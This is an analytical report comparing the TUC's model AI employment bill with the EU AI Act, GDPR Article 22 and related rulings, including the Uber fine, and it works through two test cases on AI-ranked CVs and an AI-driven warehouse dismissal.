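# The TUC's model AI employment bill compared with EU, UK and US law on AI at work

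## What the TUC's bill would require of employers

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill is a model law on employers' use of AI to make or support decisions about workers, employees and jobseekers in Great Britain. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published it on 18 April 2024, and Parliament has not enacted it. The bill is based on employment law, and workers would enforce it in an employment tribunal, the specialist court for disputes with employers. The European Union regulates much the same decisions through rules on AI products, data protection and platform work, and some American cities and states do so through audits and notices.

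Two barristers, Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters of the AI Law Consultancy at Cloisters chambers, drafted the bill for a taskforce that the TUC set up in September 2023. *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (Allen and Masters, 2024) follows the format of a bill already before the House of Commons, with explanatory notes and a placeholder for the sponsoring MP's name. According to the TUC's *The AI Bill project*, an advisory committee met three times and commented on successive drafts. Its members included the industry body TechUK, the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, the Ada Lovelace Institute, several unions and MPs from different parties. Joining the committee did not commit members to supporting the bill, and the TUC states that the policy is its own.

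The unions' argument concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. The TUC says this intensifies work, endangers health, produces discriminatory results, reduces privacy and degrades human judgment and skill. It accepts that the Equality Act 2010, the UK GDPR (Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation) and health and safety law already give workers some legal recourse. But it argues that employers explain too little and hold data that workers lack, that protection against discriminatory algorithms is weak, and that workers have little say before a system is introduced. Allen and Masters add that AI in the wrong hands depersonalises work, which they regard as an essentially human relationship.

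To show public support, the TUC cites a YouGov poll of 1,451 working adults, taken two weeks before the launch. Of these, 69% thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI, 77% opposed AI making hiring decisions and 86% opposed it making firing decisions. The first figure supports the bill's consultation duties. However, people who oppose AI making hiring or firing decisions presumably want it stopped, and the bill would let an employer go ahead once it had met the conditions.

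### When the duties apply

Almost everything in the bill depends on the phrase "high-risk decision-making". The decision must involve an AI system, which Allen and Masters define in the words the OECD adopted in November 2023, roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Filtering a spreadsheet does not count. Under section 5, the decision must also be one that an employer or its agent makes about a worker, employee or jobseeker. The system can either take the decision or support it, so involving a human does not take the decision outside the bill.

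Under section 6, a decision is "high-risk" if it has the capacity or potential to produce legal effects or "similarly significant effects", wording adapted from Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Schedule 2 lists activities that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise, including recruitment, pay, benefits, working hours, discipline, performance assessment, references and termination. The TUC likens this risk-based approach to the EU AI Act's.

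The bill's category of high-risk decision-making is broad. Allen and Masters include a supermarket system that sets shift times from footfall and weather, even though it uses no employee's data. A bottle factory's use of AI to decide how many bottles to make is not included, provided the decision does not alter anyone's shifts.

### The duties and their deadlines

Section 14 would prohibit high-risk decision-making until the employer has completed a Workplace AI Risk Assessment (WAIRA). The assessment must describe the system, its "value chain" (every step from acquiring training data to configuring the software), the logic of the decisions, the personal data involved and how the employer will monitor accuracy. It must also assess the risks to people's rights under health and safety, human rights, equality and data protection law, and set out measures to eliminate those risks.

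The employer would have to repeat the assessment at least every 12 months. Later rounds would also have to cover the effect on groups with protected characteristics such as race and sex, how often the system made errors, how often a human changed its decisions, and any harm in the workplace. In one of Allen and Masters' examples, a warehouse system flags unsafe behaviour. After a year, a manager compares 10% of the alerts with CCTV footage, records the false positives and checks whether they fall more heavily on particular groups.

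Section 15 would then require the employer to share the WAIRA with workers and employees at least one month before the decisions begin, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove or modify anything adverse. The employer would have to repeat this consultation every 12 months, but nobody would have a veto. Section 16 would also require the employer to keep a register of the systems in use, open to staff and jobseekers, and to add each system within three months of first using it. Allen and Masters took the idea from the EU's draft directive on platform work.

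The bill would give two rights to anyone adversely affected by a high-risk decision. The first is the right to an explanation, which the person would have to request in writing within three months of learning of the decision. The employer would normally have 28 days to reply, free of charge and with an explanation specific to that person's case (section 17). The second is the right to human reconsideration, which the person would have six months to request, again with a normal limit of 28 days for the answer (section 18). The reviewer would need suitable training, the ability to discuss the facts, and the power to change the decision.

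The emotion-recognition rule in section 21 is narrower than the TUC's description of it as a "red line" suggests. It prohibits high-risk decisions that use emotion-recognition technology to a person's detriment. The rule covers only technology that infers attention, emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial images. An employer could still run the software if no detrimental decision was likely to follow. A tool that inferred people's mood from the text of their emails would seem to fall outside the definition.

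Under section 39, an employer planning high-risk decision-making would have to consult the recognised union, or other employee representatives if there is none, at least a month ahead and then every 12 months, "with a view to reaching agreement". This duty is modelled on the existing law on collective redundancies. Section 38 would let a union request the data about its members that the employer uses, or proposes to use, for AI decisions. A request could cover the previous 52 weeks, and the employer would have two months to provide the data, anonymised unless members agree otherwise in writing. The bill would also give employees a right to disconnect from work outside their normal hours, subject to emergencies and collective agreements.

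### Discrimination, dismissal and remedies

The bill's discrimination rules address the "black box" problem, in which a rejected applicant, and often the employer who bought the tool, cannot see how it reached its decision. Under the current Equality Act, a claimant must first establish facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. Section 29 of the bill would remove that step where the claimant alleges that the discrimination resulted from reliance on an AI system. The employer would have to prove that neither the system nor the people using it had discriminated, or the tribunal would have to find against it.

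The employer's only defence is to show that it did not create or modify the tool, that it audited the tool for discrimination at each stage of the value chain before using it, and that it then had monitored safeguards to stop staff from using the tool in a discriminatory way. Under section 40, a tribunal judging the audit would consider guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, technical standards and certification by an approved body. An employer loses the defence if it uses the tool for a purpose it did not envisage when acquiring it.

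Allen and Masters work through several cases, and the claimant does not always win. In one, a bought-in system assigns staff to project teams with no human review, and a woman complains that she is repeatedly assigned to inferior projects. Her employer cannot explain why, but it wins because it audited the system beforehand and assesses the effect on protected groups every year. In another, an employer audited its tool and required managers to record their reasons, but its defence fails because nobody checked what they wrote.

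So a woman who suffered discrimination could receive nothing from her employer at the tribunal. The bill preserves claims against others in the value chain, such as the vendor, but she would need a basis for suing outside the Equality Act's provisions on work. The defence also gives employers a reason to buy tools rather than build them, since a firm that writes or adapts its own tool cannot use the defence, however carefully it tests. And it is hard to see how a purchaser could audit a vendor's training data, unless it can rely on certification instead.

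Section 33 would make it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee if the main reason was "unfair reliance" on high-risk decision-making. The right would apply from the first day in the job, whereas most employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal when Allen and Masters were drafting the bill. The employer would have to show that the decision-making was fair, and the tribunal would have to examine how far the employer had complied with sections 14 to 18 and 21. The bill does not define "unfair reliance".

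Anyone personally affected by a breach of sections 14 to 18 would have six months to complain to a tribunal, and again the employer would have to show that it complied. The tribunal could make a declaration, award compensation (including for injury to feelings) and recommend steps for the employer to take within at most 52 weeks. An employer that culpably ignored a recommendation would have to pay more compensation. Allen and Masters suggest that a tribunal could recommend that the employer stop using a system whose main parameters it cannot explain. Each side ordinarily pays its own tribunal costs, as Allen and Masters note, so a losing claimant would not usually have to pay the employer's legal bill.

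Regulators would have a small role. They could demand to see WAIRAs and registers, and an employer that withheld them without a reasonable excuse would commit an offence. But the bill sets no fine for running a system that nobody has assessed. Enforcement would depend almost entirely on individuals and unions who know their rights and are willing to sue.

### Two test cases

In the screening case, an employer buys an AI tool that ranks CVs, and a recruiter glances at the ranking and rejects an applicant. In the dismissal case, adapted from an example in Allen and Masters' notes, a warehouse employee loses her job after six months because of three AI-issued warnings that no human reconsidered.

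The bill applies despite the recruiter's glance, because the tool supported the decision and recruitment is on the Schedule 2 list. The employer had to complete a WAIRA and consult its existing staff for a month before switching the tool on, but section 15 did not require it to consult applicants. The rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and for a competent person to reconsider the decision. She must first find out that software ranked her CV, which the employer does not have to tell her, and the register where she might discover it can be three months out of date. The employer also does not have to keep the post open while it reconsiders, so somebody else may already have the job even if her challenge succeeds.

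If she alleges that the ranking penalised her for her sex or race, the employer must disprove this or establish the audit defence. The recruiter's lack of care would not necessarily defeat that defence, since the employer in the project-team example won even though there was no human review.

The warehouse employee has a stronger case. Each warning is itself a high-risk decision, because disciplinary steps are on the list, and her short service does not prevent her from claiming. In the original example, the employee had asked for a human to reconsider all three warnings, was dismissed before this happened, and disputed the misconduct at the disciplinary hearing. Allen and Masters conclude that the dismissal was automatically unfair. She could also apply for interim relief, an order that can keep her contract running until the tribunal decides.

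That conclusion depends heavily on her having asked the employer to reconsider. The duty arises only on request, and the employer then has 28 days. If she had said nothing, or had asked a week before her dismissal, the employer would not have breached section 18. It would still have to show that its reliance on the warnings was fair, and a missing WAIRA or a failure to consult would count against it. But if it had completed the WAIRA and consulted, the employer would have a real argument, and the outcome would depend on how a tribunal interpreted "unfair reliance".

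### Weak points in the draft

Some of the bill's faults are slips that a parliamentary drafter would catch. Two of the qualifications for a reviewer are identical, and the clause for enforcing union consultation cites sections 198A and 198B of the trade union statute when the new duty is in section 198C. An apparent slip in section 18 could do damage. The section excuses the employer from reconsidering a decision where it is not reasonably practicable to provide an explanation, wording that seems to have been carried over by mistake from section 17. Read literally, it would make the right to human reconsideration weaker for systems that are harder to explain.

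The same qualification, "reasonably practicable", limits the contents of the WAIRA, the register and the right to an explanation. Allen and Masters interpret it in employers' favour. In one example, an AI tool uses data on more than a million people to target adverts for nursing jobs, and a man complains that he has never seen one. They conclude that the employer need not work out why. Ministers could narrow the phrase by regulation. Until they did, an employer's best excuse for not explaining a decision might be that the product it had chosen to buy was too hard to understand.

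The bill leaves its compensation caps blank. The maximum awards for breaching the main duties, misusing emotion recognition, failing to consult representatives and ignoring a recommendation are all written as "£xx", and ministers would set the amounts later. That is reasonable in a model bill, but it means nobody can say whether a large employer would find it cheaper to comply or to pay.

The bill's duties also differ in whom they cover. The bill protects employees and "workers", a wider legal category that includes people who personally do work for a firm without a full employment contract. It leaves out the genuinely self-employed, for whom the firm is a client or customer. *Make Work Pay* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), a consultation that opened on 14 October, seeks views on employment status and on protections for the self-employed, so the boundary between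 workers and the self-employed may change independently of the bill. Section 39 refers throughout to employees, while the WAIRA, direct consultation, explanation and reconsideration also cover workers. An employer whose warehouse staff were mostly workers in this sense would have to consult each of them directly, but would not have to consult their union on their behalf.

### Employers' objections

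In 2026, employers publicly criticised a government proposal for a duty to consult on monitoring technology as too burdensome and too broad. The same complaints apply to the TUC's bill, although they were not aimed at it. The British Retail Consortium's *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation* describes such a duty as the most burdensome option for employers and finds the threshold for consulting unclear when the technology changes so fast.

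The proposal appeared in the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, and ministers shared some of these doubts. They reasoned that a broad definition would burden employers disproportionately, while a narrow one would encourage them to keep their practices just outside it. Redundancy consultation, the model for section 39, suits one-off events, whereas firms tend to introduce software through pilots, updates and gradual extensions. Small firms may lack the staff to run the process, and delay could put employers off useful technology.

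The bill would partly ease the burden of these requirements. The Act would take effect two years after it was passed, unless ministers brought provisions in earlier. Developers could test new systems in a regulatory "sandbox" supervised by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, with specified parts of the Act suspended. Ministers could also exempt firms with fewer than ten employees from sections 14 to 18 and from the union's right to data. These firms would have to comply unless ministers used this power, which does not extend to union consultation or to the discrimination and dismissal rules.

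The reply is weaker on breadth. Employers may try to rebut the Schedule 2 presumption, and ministers may issue guidance on how to do so. Without that guidance, the safe course is to treat every listed use as high-risk, including the supermarket's shift planner. The point about updates also has some merit. The annual cycle roughly accommodates gradual change, but it is unclear from the text whether a major mid-year upgrade would restart the month's consultation.

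### Where the bill stood in late 2026

Of the TUC's proposals, consultation has come closest to government policy. Labour's Plan to Make Work Pay promised that before introducing surveillance technology, employers would at least have to consult, negotiate and try to reach agreement with the union or, where there was none, with elected staff representatives. The minister Lord Leong repeated the commitment in a written answer of 30 September 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025).

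The UK government was more cautious than the TUC in its consultation of 8 July to 30 September 2026, which the law firm Littler called the first significant step towards delivering Labour's commitments. It put forward a statutory code of practice, a legal duty to consult and negotiate, and non-statutory guidance, and said it could legitimately decide not to intervene if the evidence showed no clear problem. Tribunals could adjust compensation by up to 25% where an employer unreasonably ignored the code, but only if the claimant had won another claim, such as unfair dismissal or discrimination. Even the legal duty would match only sections 15 and 39 of the TUC's bill, and would not create a right to an explanation or change the burden of proof. The government's proposals are broader than the TUC's in one respect, because they also cover monitoring technology that doesn't use AI.

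The TUC's response of 28 September 2026, *Make Work Pay*, welcomed the consultation and quoted Labour's own promise. It argued that employers introduce monitoring without consulting anyone, and lose trust and the benefit of what workers know about the job as a result. It cited a survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, more than 70% of whom had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey dates from 2020 and covers a single union, so it is weak evidence about the whole workforce in 2026. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) summarises the Communication Workers Union's submission, which gave examples from postal, telecoms, technology and financial work, and argued that the resulting stress, sickness absence and staff turnover are expensive for employers as well.

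The government promised to publish a response once it had analysed the submissions, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. On 3 December, Hodge (2026) wrote of growing fears that employers are too quick to mine workers' personal information. The article's title, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, suggests that ministers were still undecided.

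## How the EU AI Act treats AI used in employment

The TUC's bill regulates employers, who often buy AI tools that they cannot inspect. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, also regulates the companies that make these tools, which it calls providers. It uses the term "deployers" for organisations that use AI systems, such as employers. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must ensure that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

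Regulating the product first makes sense because a CV-ranking tool that marks women down may do so at hundreds of employers at once. None of those employers can see the training data, and each rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. Correcting the tool before it goes on sale protects all the applicants, including those who would never suspect anything or could not afford to sue. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, adds that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached its result, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage. The bill's audit defence instead leaves each purchaser to check the vendor's work.

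One set of rules also suits a single market, because a provider that complies can sell in every member state without adapting its product to 27 national laws. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, so it applies to British and American vendors that sell there.

### Which systems are high-risk

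Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk, and point 4 deals with employment. Its first part covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular to target job adverts, filter applications and evaluate candidates. The second covers systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour. Recital 57, quoted in AIPOWW's *European Union*, justifies this by the effect these systems have on careers and livelihoods and the danger that they repeat historical discrimination. The employment category also covers freelancers and platform workers, whereas the bill leaves out the genuinely self-employed.

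The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify systems by their intended purpose, so a system stays on the high-risk list even if a human makes the final decision. The Commission also treats several programs, including separate AI agents, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so splitting the work among them does not avoid the high-risk classification. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

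Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is on the list. A provider can claim the exemption if its system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

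The European Commission's examples are software that schedules interviews, checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register, or organises CVs into a searchable database, none of which has much influence on who gets the job.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR: automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Without this rule, a provider could claim the exemption for a suitability score by describing it as preparation for the recruiter's decision. The rule can also apply to tools designed to protect people. Software that looks for bias in past hiring decisions is exempt if it uses anonymised data, but not if it evaluates individual recruiters, because it then profiles them.

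Under the bill, whether a system is high-risk depends on what its decisions could do to a person, while under the Act it depends on what the provider intended the system for. For example, Allen and Masters count the supermarket's footfall-based shift scheduler as high-risk. The scheduler does not allocate tasks by behaviour or traits, so under the Act it is high-risk only if it is intended to make decisions affecting the terms of the working relationship. The European Commission counts a significant change to someone's regular hours as such a decision, but not day-to-day adjustments such as moving a lunch break within a shift. A scheduler would therefore probably be high-risk if it regularly changed people's usual hours, but not if it only moved them around within those hours. If the supermarket also used punctuality records or managers' ratings to schedule shifts, the system would clearly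 be high-risk.

The Act's approach lets vendors know their obligations before they sell a system, but it could also be evaded. For example, a vendor could sell a general-purpose assistant that an employer then uses to rank CVs. To address this, Article 25 treats an employer as the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if the employer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Many personnel departments could take on those duties without realising it.

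### What providers and employers must do

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine the training and test data for bias, and write technical documentation. The system must keep logs automatically and come with instructions that explain its accuracy and limitations. A human overseer must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

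The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. For employment systems the assessment is internal, so no outside body has to examine the product. The provider also decides whether an Article 6(3) exemption applies, though it must document its reasons, register the system and show authorities the documentation if they ask. The Act's aim of fixing problems before sale therefore depends heavily on providers checking their own products honestly.

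Article 26 sets out employers' duties. An employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If an employer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

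Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell anyone the system makes or helps to make decisions about, including job applicants. This is an advantage over the bill, which does not require employers to tell applicants about the software. But Article 26 does not require the employer to consult workers, whereas the bill requires a month of consultation. Unions have to look for consultation rights in other EU or national law.

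Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives no right to have a human reconsider the decision and sets no deadline for the explanation, whereas the bill normally allows 28 days. However, Article 86 does not contain the bill's general excuse that an explanation was not "reasonably practicable".

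The maximum fine for breaching the main provider duties or Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices it is €35 million or 7%. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts. The TUC's bill has only a placeholder, "£xx", instead of an amount. Fines under the Act go to public authorities, and the Act gives the injured worker no claim for compensation. The 3% ceiling does not cover Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends largely on national law.

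### The Act's assessments and the WAIRA

The Act's closest equivalent to the bill's WAIRA is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. It is required only of public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A supermarket or private warehouse that uses AI to hire and dismiss staff does not have to carry one out. The provider's risk management under Article 9 partly overlaps with these assessments.

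| | WAIRA | Provider's risk management (Article 9) | Fundamental rights assessment (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Any employer planning high-risk decision-making, unless ministers exempt the smallest firms | The company that makes the system | Mainly public bodies and private firms providing public services |
| When | Before the decisions start, then at least every 12 months | Throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates when circumstances change |
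| Who receives the results | Workers, at least a month ahead, and regulators on request | Authorities on request; employers receive instructions on the remaining risks | The market surveillance authority |
| What follows a breach | A tribunal claim by the person affected | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Penalties under national law |

The provider of an AI system knows the training data better than any customer, but not the workplace where the system is used. For example, it can measure how often a monitoring system mistakes a stretch for a pause in work, but only the employer knows that its managers dismiss people after three alerts. The Workplace AI Risk Assessment (WAIRA) in the TUC's bill would cover both kinds of risk in one document shown to staff. The AI Act does not require this of most private employers, though data protection law may require them to carry out a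 separate impact assessment.

The Commission has also produced a method for EU-funded AI researchers to assess AI's effects on rights. It rates likelihood and severity separately for each right on a four-level scale and does not average across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Employers could usefully borrow this approach for a WAIRA, since good data security should not offset discrimination.

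### Emotion recognition

The Act's strictest employment rule, in Article 5, has prohibited the sale or use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A worker need not show that the system caused harm. The TUC's bill bans only detrimental decisions, so an employer that used cameras to gauge the mood of its call centre staff, but never acted on the results, would break the Act but not the bill.

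The bill is stricter in other ways. It covers software that infers attention or intentions, while the Act's ban mentions only emotions, and it has no exception for safety. If a system that detects panic in forklift drivers to prevent collisions also led to a driver's dismissal, the bill would prohibit that decision. Under the Act, the employer could defend the collision warnings as a safety measure, but would struggle to defend using them for discipline. Both rules concern biometric data, so software that infers mood from emails would probably fall outside both.

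### Stronger national rules

Article 2(11) allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce laws that are "more favourable to workers" in protecting their rights when employers use AI. They may also encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. This is an exception, because a law meant to create a single market would normally stop member states from adding their own requirements. The European Commission therefore describes the Act's employment provisions as a minimum standard.

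An EU country could therefore probably enact most of the TUC's bill. Its provisions on the WAIRA, consultation and human reconsideration all concern how employers use AI, and Article 2(11) allows national laws that give workers more protection in that area. A national law on how vendors build their software would be harder to defend. This weakens the complaint that the Act fixes a low level of protection for workers, although the option does little for workers in a country whose parliament does not use it.

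### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which took effect six days earlier according to the law firm COBALT, postponed the duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to member states being slow to set up authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

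IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission missed its February deadline for the classification guidelines, and that more than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission published its draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

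The Omnibus also made smaller changes that affect employers:

- They must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The previous duty was to ensure a sufficient level as far as possible.
- They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The safeguards include deleting the data afterwards. This would make it easier to carry out the kind of audit the bill encourages, though the Omnibus does not oblige deployers to do one.
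- An employer that turns a general tool into a high-risk system can ask the original provider for documentation and technical access, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a change.
- Companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms also get the lower fine ceiling for most breaches.

The most important consequence for workers may be the exemption for older systems. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market or in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Postponing the duties also moved this cut-off to December 2027. The European Parliament and Council made clear that one lawful sale before that date exempts later copies of the same model. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no final date for those used by private employers.

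Personnel software changes often, so many products may lose this protection within a few years. But it is unclear how authorities will recognise a significant change. The Act's recitals equate it with a "substantial modification", a test that refers to the product's initial conformity assessment, and these older products never had one.

### Too much regulation, or too long a wait

Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act overregulation that demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU has only gained time. Small vendors have the most reason to agree, since they must document and monitor a CV-ranking tool much as a large company would. However, employment systems don't need an outside assessor, and tools that only schedule or sort can be exempt. The European Parliament and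 Council concede that the burden has been heavier than expected, but blame delays in finishing standards and setting up authorities. If they are right, that is a reason to finish the standards rather than drop the duties.

Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that simplification has left workers waiting for protection. They discuss machinery, such as forklifts with automatic braking, which the Omnibus moved out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The same objection applies to hiring and dismissal software, because the Act's duties for it begin sixteen months later than planned.

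The Omnibus postponed both the technical duties in Articles 9 to 15 and the duty to tell workers and applicants that AI is being used. Lawmakers can defend the delay on the grounds that vendors cannot sensibly build to standards that do not exist, and that discrimination, dismissal and data protection law still apply in the meantime. This is convincing for the technical duties, but much less so for the duty to inform, which requires no technical standard. Employers did need to know which systems were high-risk, but CV-ranking tools were always easy to classify.

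AIPOWW's more basic objection is that an isolated high-risk category for employment cannot fully protect workers. It notes that the Parliament gave the file to its internal market and civil liberties committees and did not make workers a priority. That may help explain why the Act gives workers information about AI systems but no say in whether their employer adopts them.

### The test cases under the Act

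If both employers were in an EU country, the Act would do almost nothing for the rejected applicant in December 2026. The employer would not have to tell her about the ranking or make the recruiter do more than glance at it. As COBALT notes, the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August, but they mainly concern AI-generated content and systems that people deal with directly, such as chatbots.

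A claim to an explanation under Article 86 would probably fail, even though the Omnibus did not postpone that article. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are not yet in force, and Article 111(2) excludes systems already in use from everything except the Article 5 prohibitions. That exclusion covers any tool that ranked her CV in 2026.

From 2 December 2027, her position will depend on the age of the tool. It will not improve if the same model was on the market earlier and its design has not changed significantly. If the tool is new, it is high-risk, and it cannot be exempt because ranking candidates by suitability is profiling. The provider must then have examined its data for bias, and the employer must tell her about the tool and explain its role if she asks. The recruiter's glance may breach the oversight duty, particularly if the instructions call for a proper review. She can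 complain to the market surveillance authority, and an equality body can obtain documents through that authority, which might help her prove discrimination under national law. She cannot use the Act to make the employer reconsider her application.

Today, the dismissed warehouse employee has no more protection than the applicant, unless the system inferred her emotions from her face or voice when it issued the warnings. In that case, the employer may already have broken the Article 5 ban. From December 2027, a new system that monitored her and issued warnings would be high-risk. The only likely exception is for systems used purely for safety or to protect property, and an employer that used the alerts for discipline could not rely on it.

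Her employer would have had to tell her and her representatives about the system before using it, and to put a competent person in charge of overseeing it. If nobody had that job, the employer would risk a fine. She could ask for an explanation of the warnings and the dismissal. The employer must keep logs for at least six months, so the records of her first warning should still exist if she asks promptly. Under the TUC's bill she could argue that the dismissal was automatically unfair. The AI Act has no rule on unfair dismissal, so any compensation or return to work would depend on national law.

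## GDPR Article 22 and the Platform Work Directive

Under the AI Act, a worker's protection depends largely on what a vendor intended its software to do. The EU's GDPR instead gives rights to anyone whose data an organisation uses, whatever the technology. Employees, applicants and the self-employed can all see their data, have errors corrected, complain to a regulator and claim compensation in court.

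This breadth matters because much of the software that disciplines workers is not AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports an OECD survey in which 67% of US firms used software to sanction workers, against 4% in Europe, and most of the tools were not AI. Stan attributes the gap to the law, but a survey of what firms use cannot establish that by itself. A program that issues a warning after every third late arrival is covered by the GDPR, but it would probably fall outside both the bill and the AI Act because it applies a fixed rule and infers nothing.

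The weakness of this approach is that it protects data rather than working conditions. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that an employer can comply with every data protection rule and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts.

### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that workers are free to refuse.

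An employer that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain its own safeguards. The employer must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or trade union membership. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

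Allen and Masters took their bill's effects test from this article and made it more precise by tying "legal effects" to a person's rights in contract, common law, tort and a list of statutes. But they dropped the word "solely", so an employer has the same duties under the bill whether its recruiter studies every CV or only glances at a ranking. Under Article 22, whether the applicant has any of these rights can depend on how much the recruiter was involved.

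Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by adding token human review. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight. Token review is hard to prove, though, because only the employer knows how long the recruiter looked at an application or how often she departs from the ranking.

There is still a good argument for keeping "solely". The word gives employers a reason to put a competent person in charge of decisions, because Article 22 does not apply when that person exercises real judgment. The bill gives employers no such incentive. But the argument assumes that human involvement solves the problem, and people often defer to a score even when they have the power to overrule it.

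### What the courts and regulators have added

The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the calculation, and the lender could not, because it had never seen it.

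A CV-ranking vendor looks much like a credit agency in this respect. The comparison is imperfect because a vendor often processes applications on the employer's instructions, whereas SCHUFA produced its scores as its own business. But the reasoning in the SCHUFA case still makes it hard for an employer to argue that a ranking it nearly always follows is only advice.

In Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed with different data might be. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which decides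 what the person may see. The bill excuses employers from giving an explanation when doing so is not "reasonably practicable", and EU law now looks stricter on that point, at least for solely automated decisions.

The rulings closest to the dismissal case came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, in claims brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. It also ordered Ola to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it used when allocating work, and rejected the companies' broad claims of trade secrecy.

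The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for the same practice. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. It also failed to inform them properly. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, told reporters that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, ranks the fine as the second largest under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

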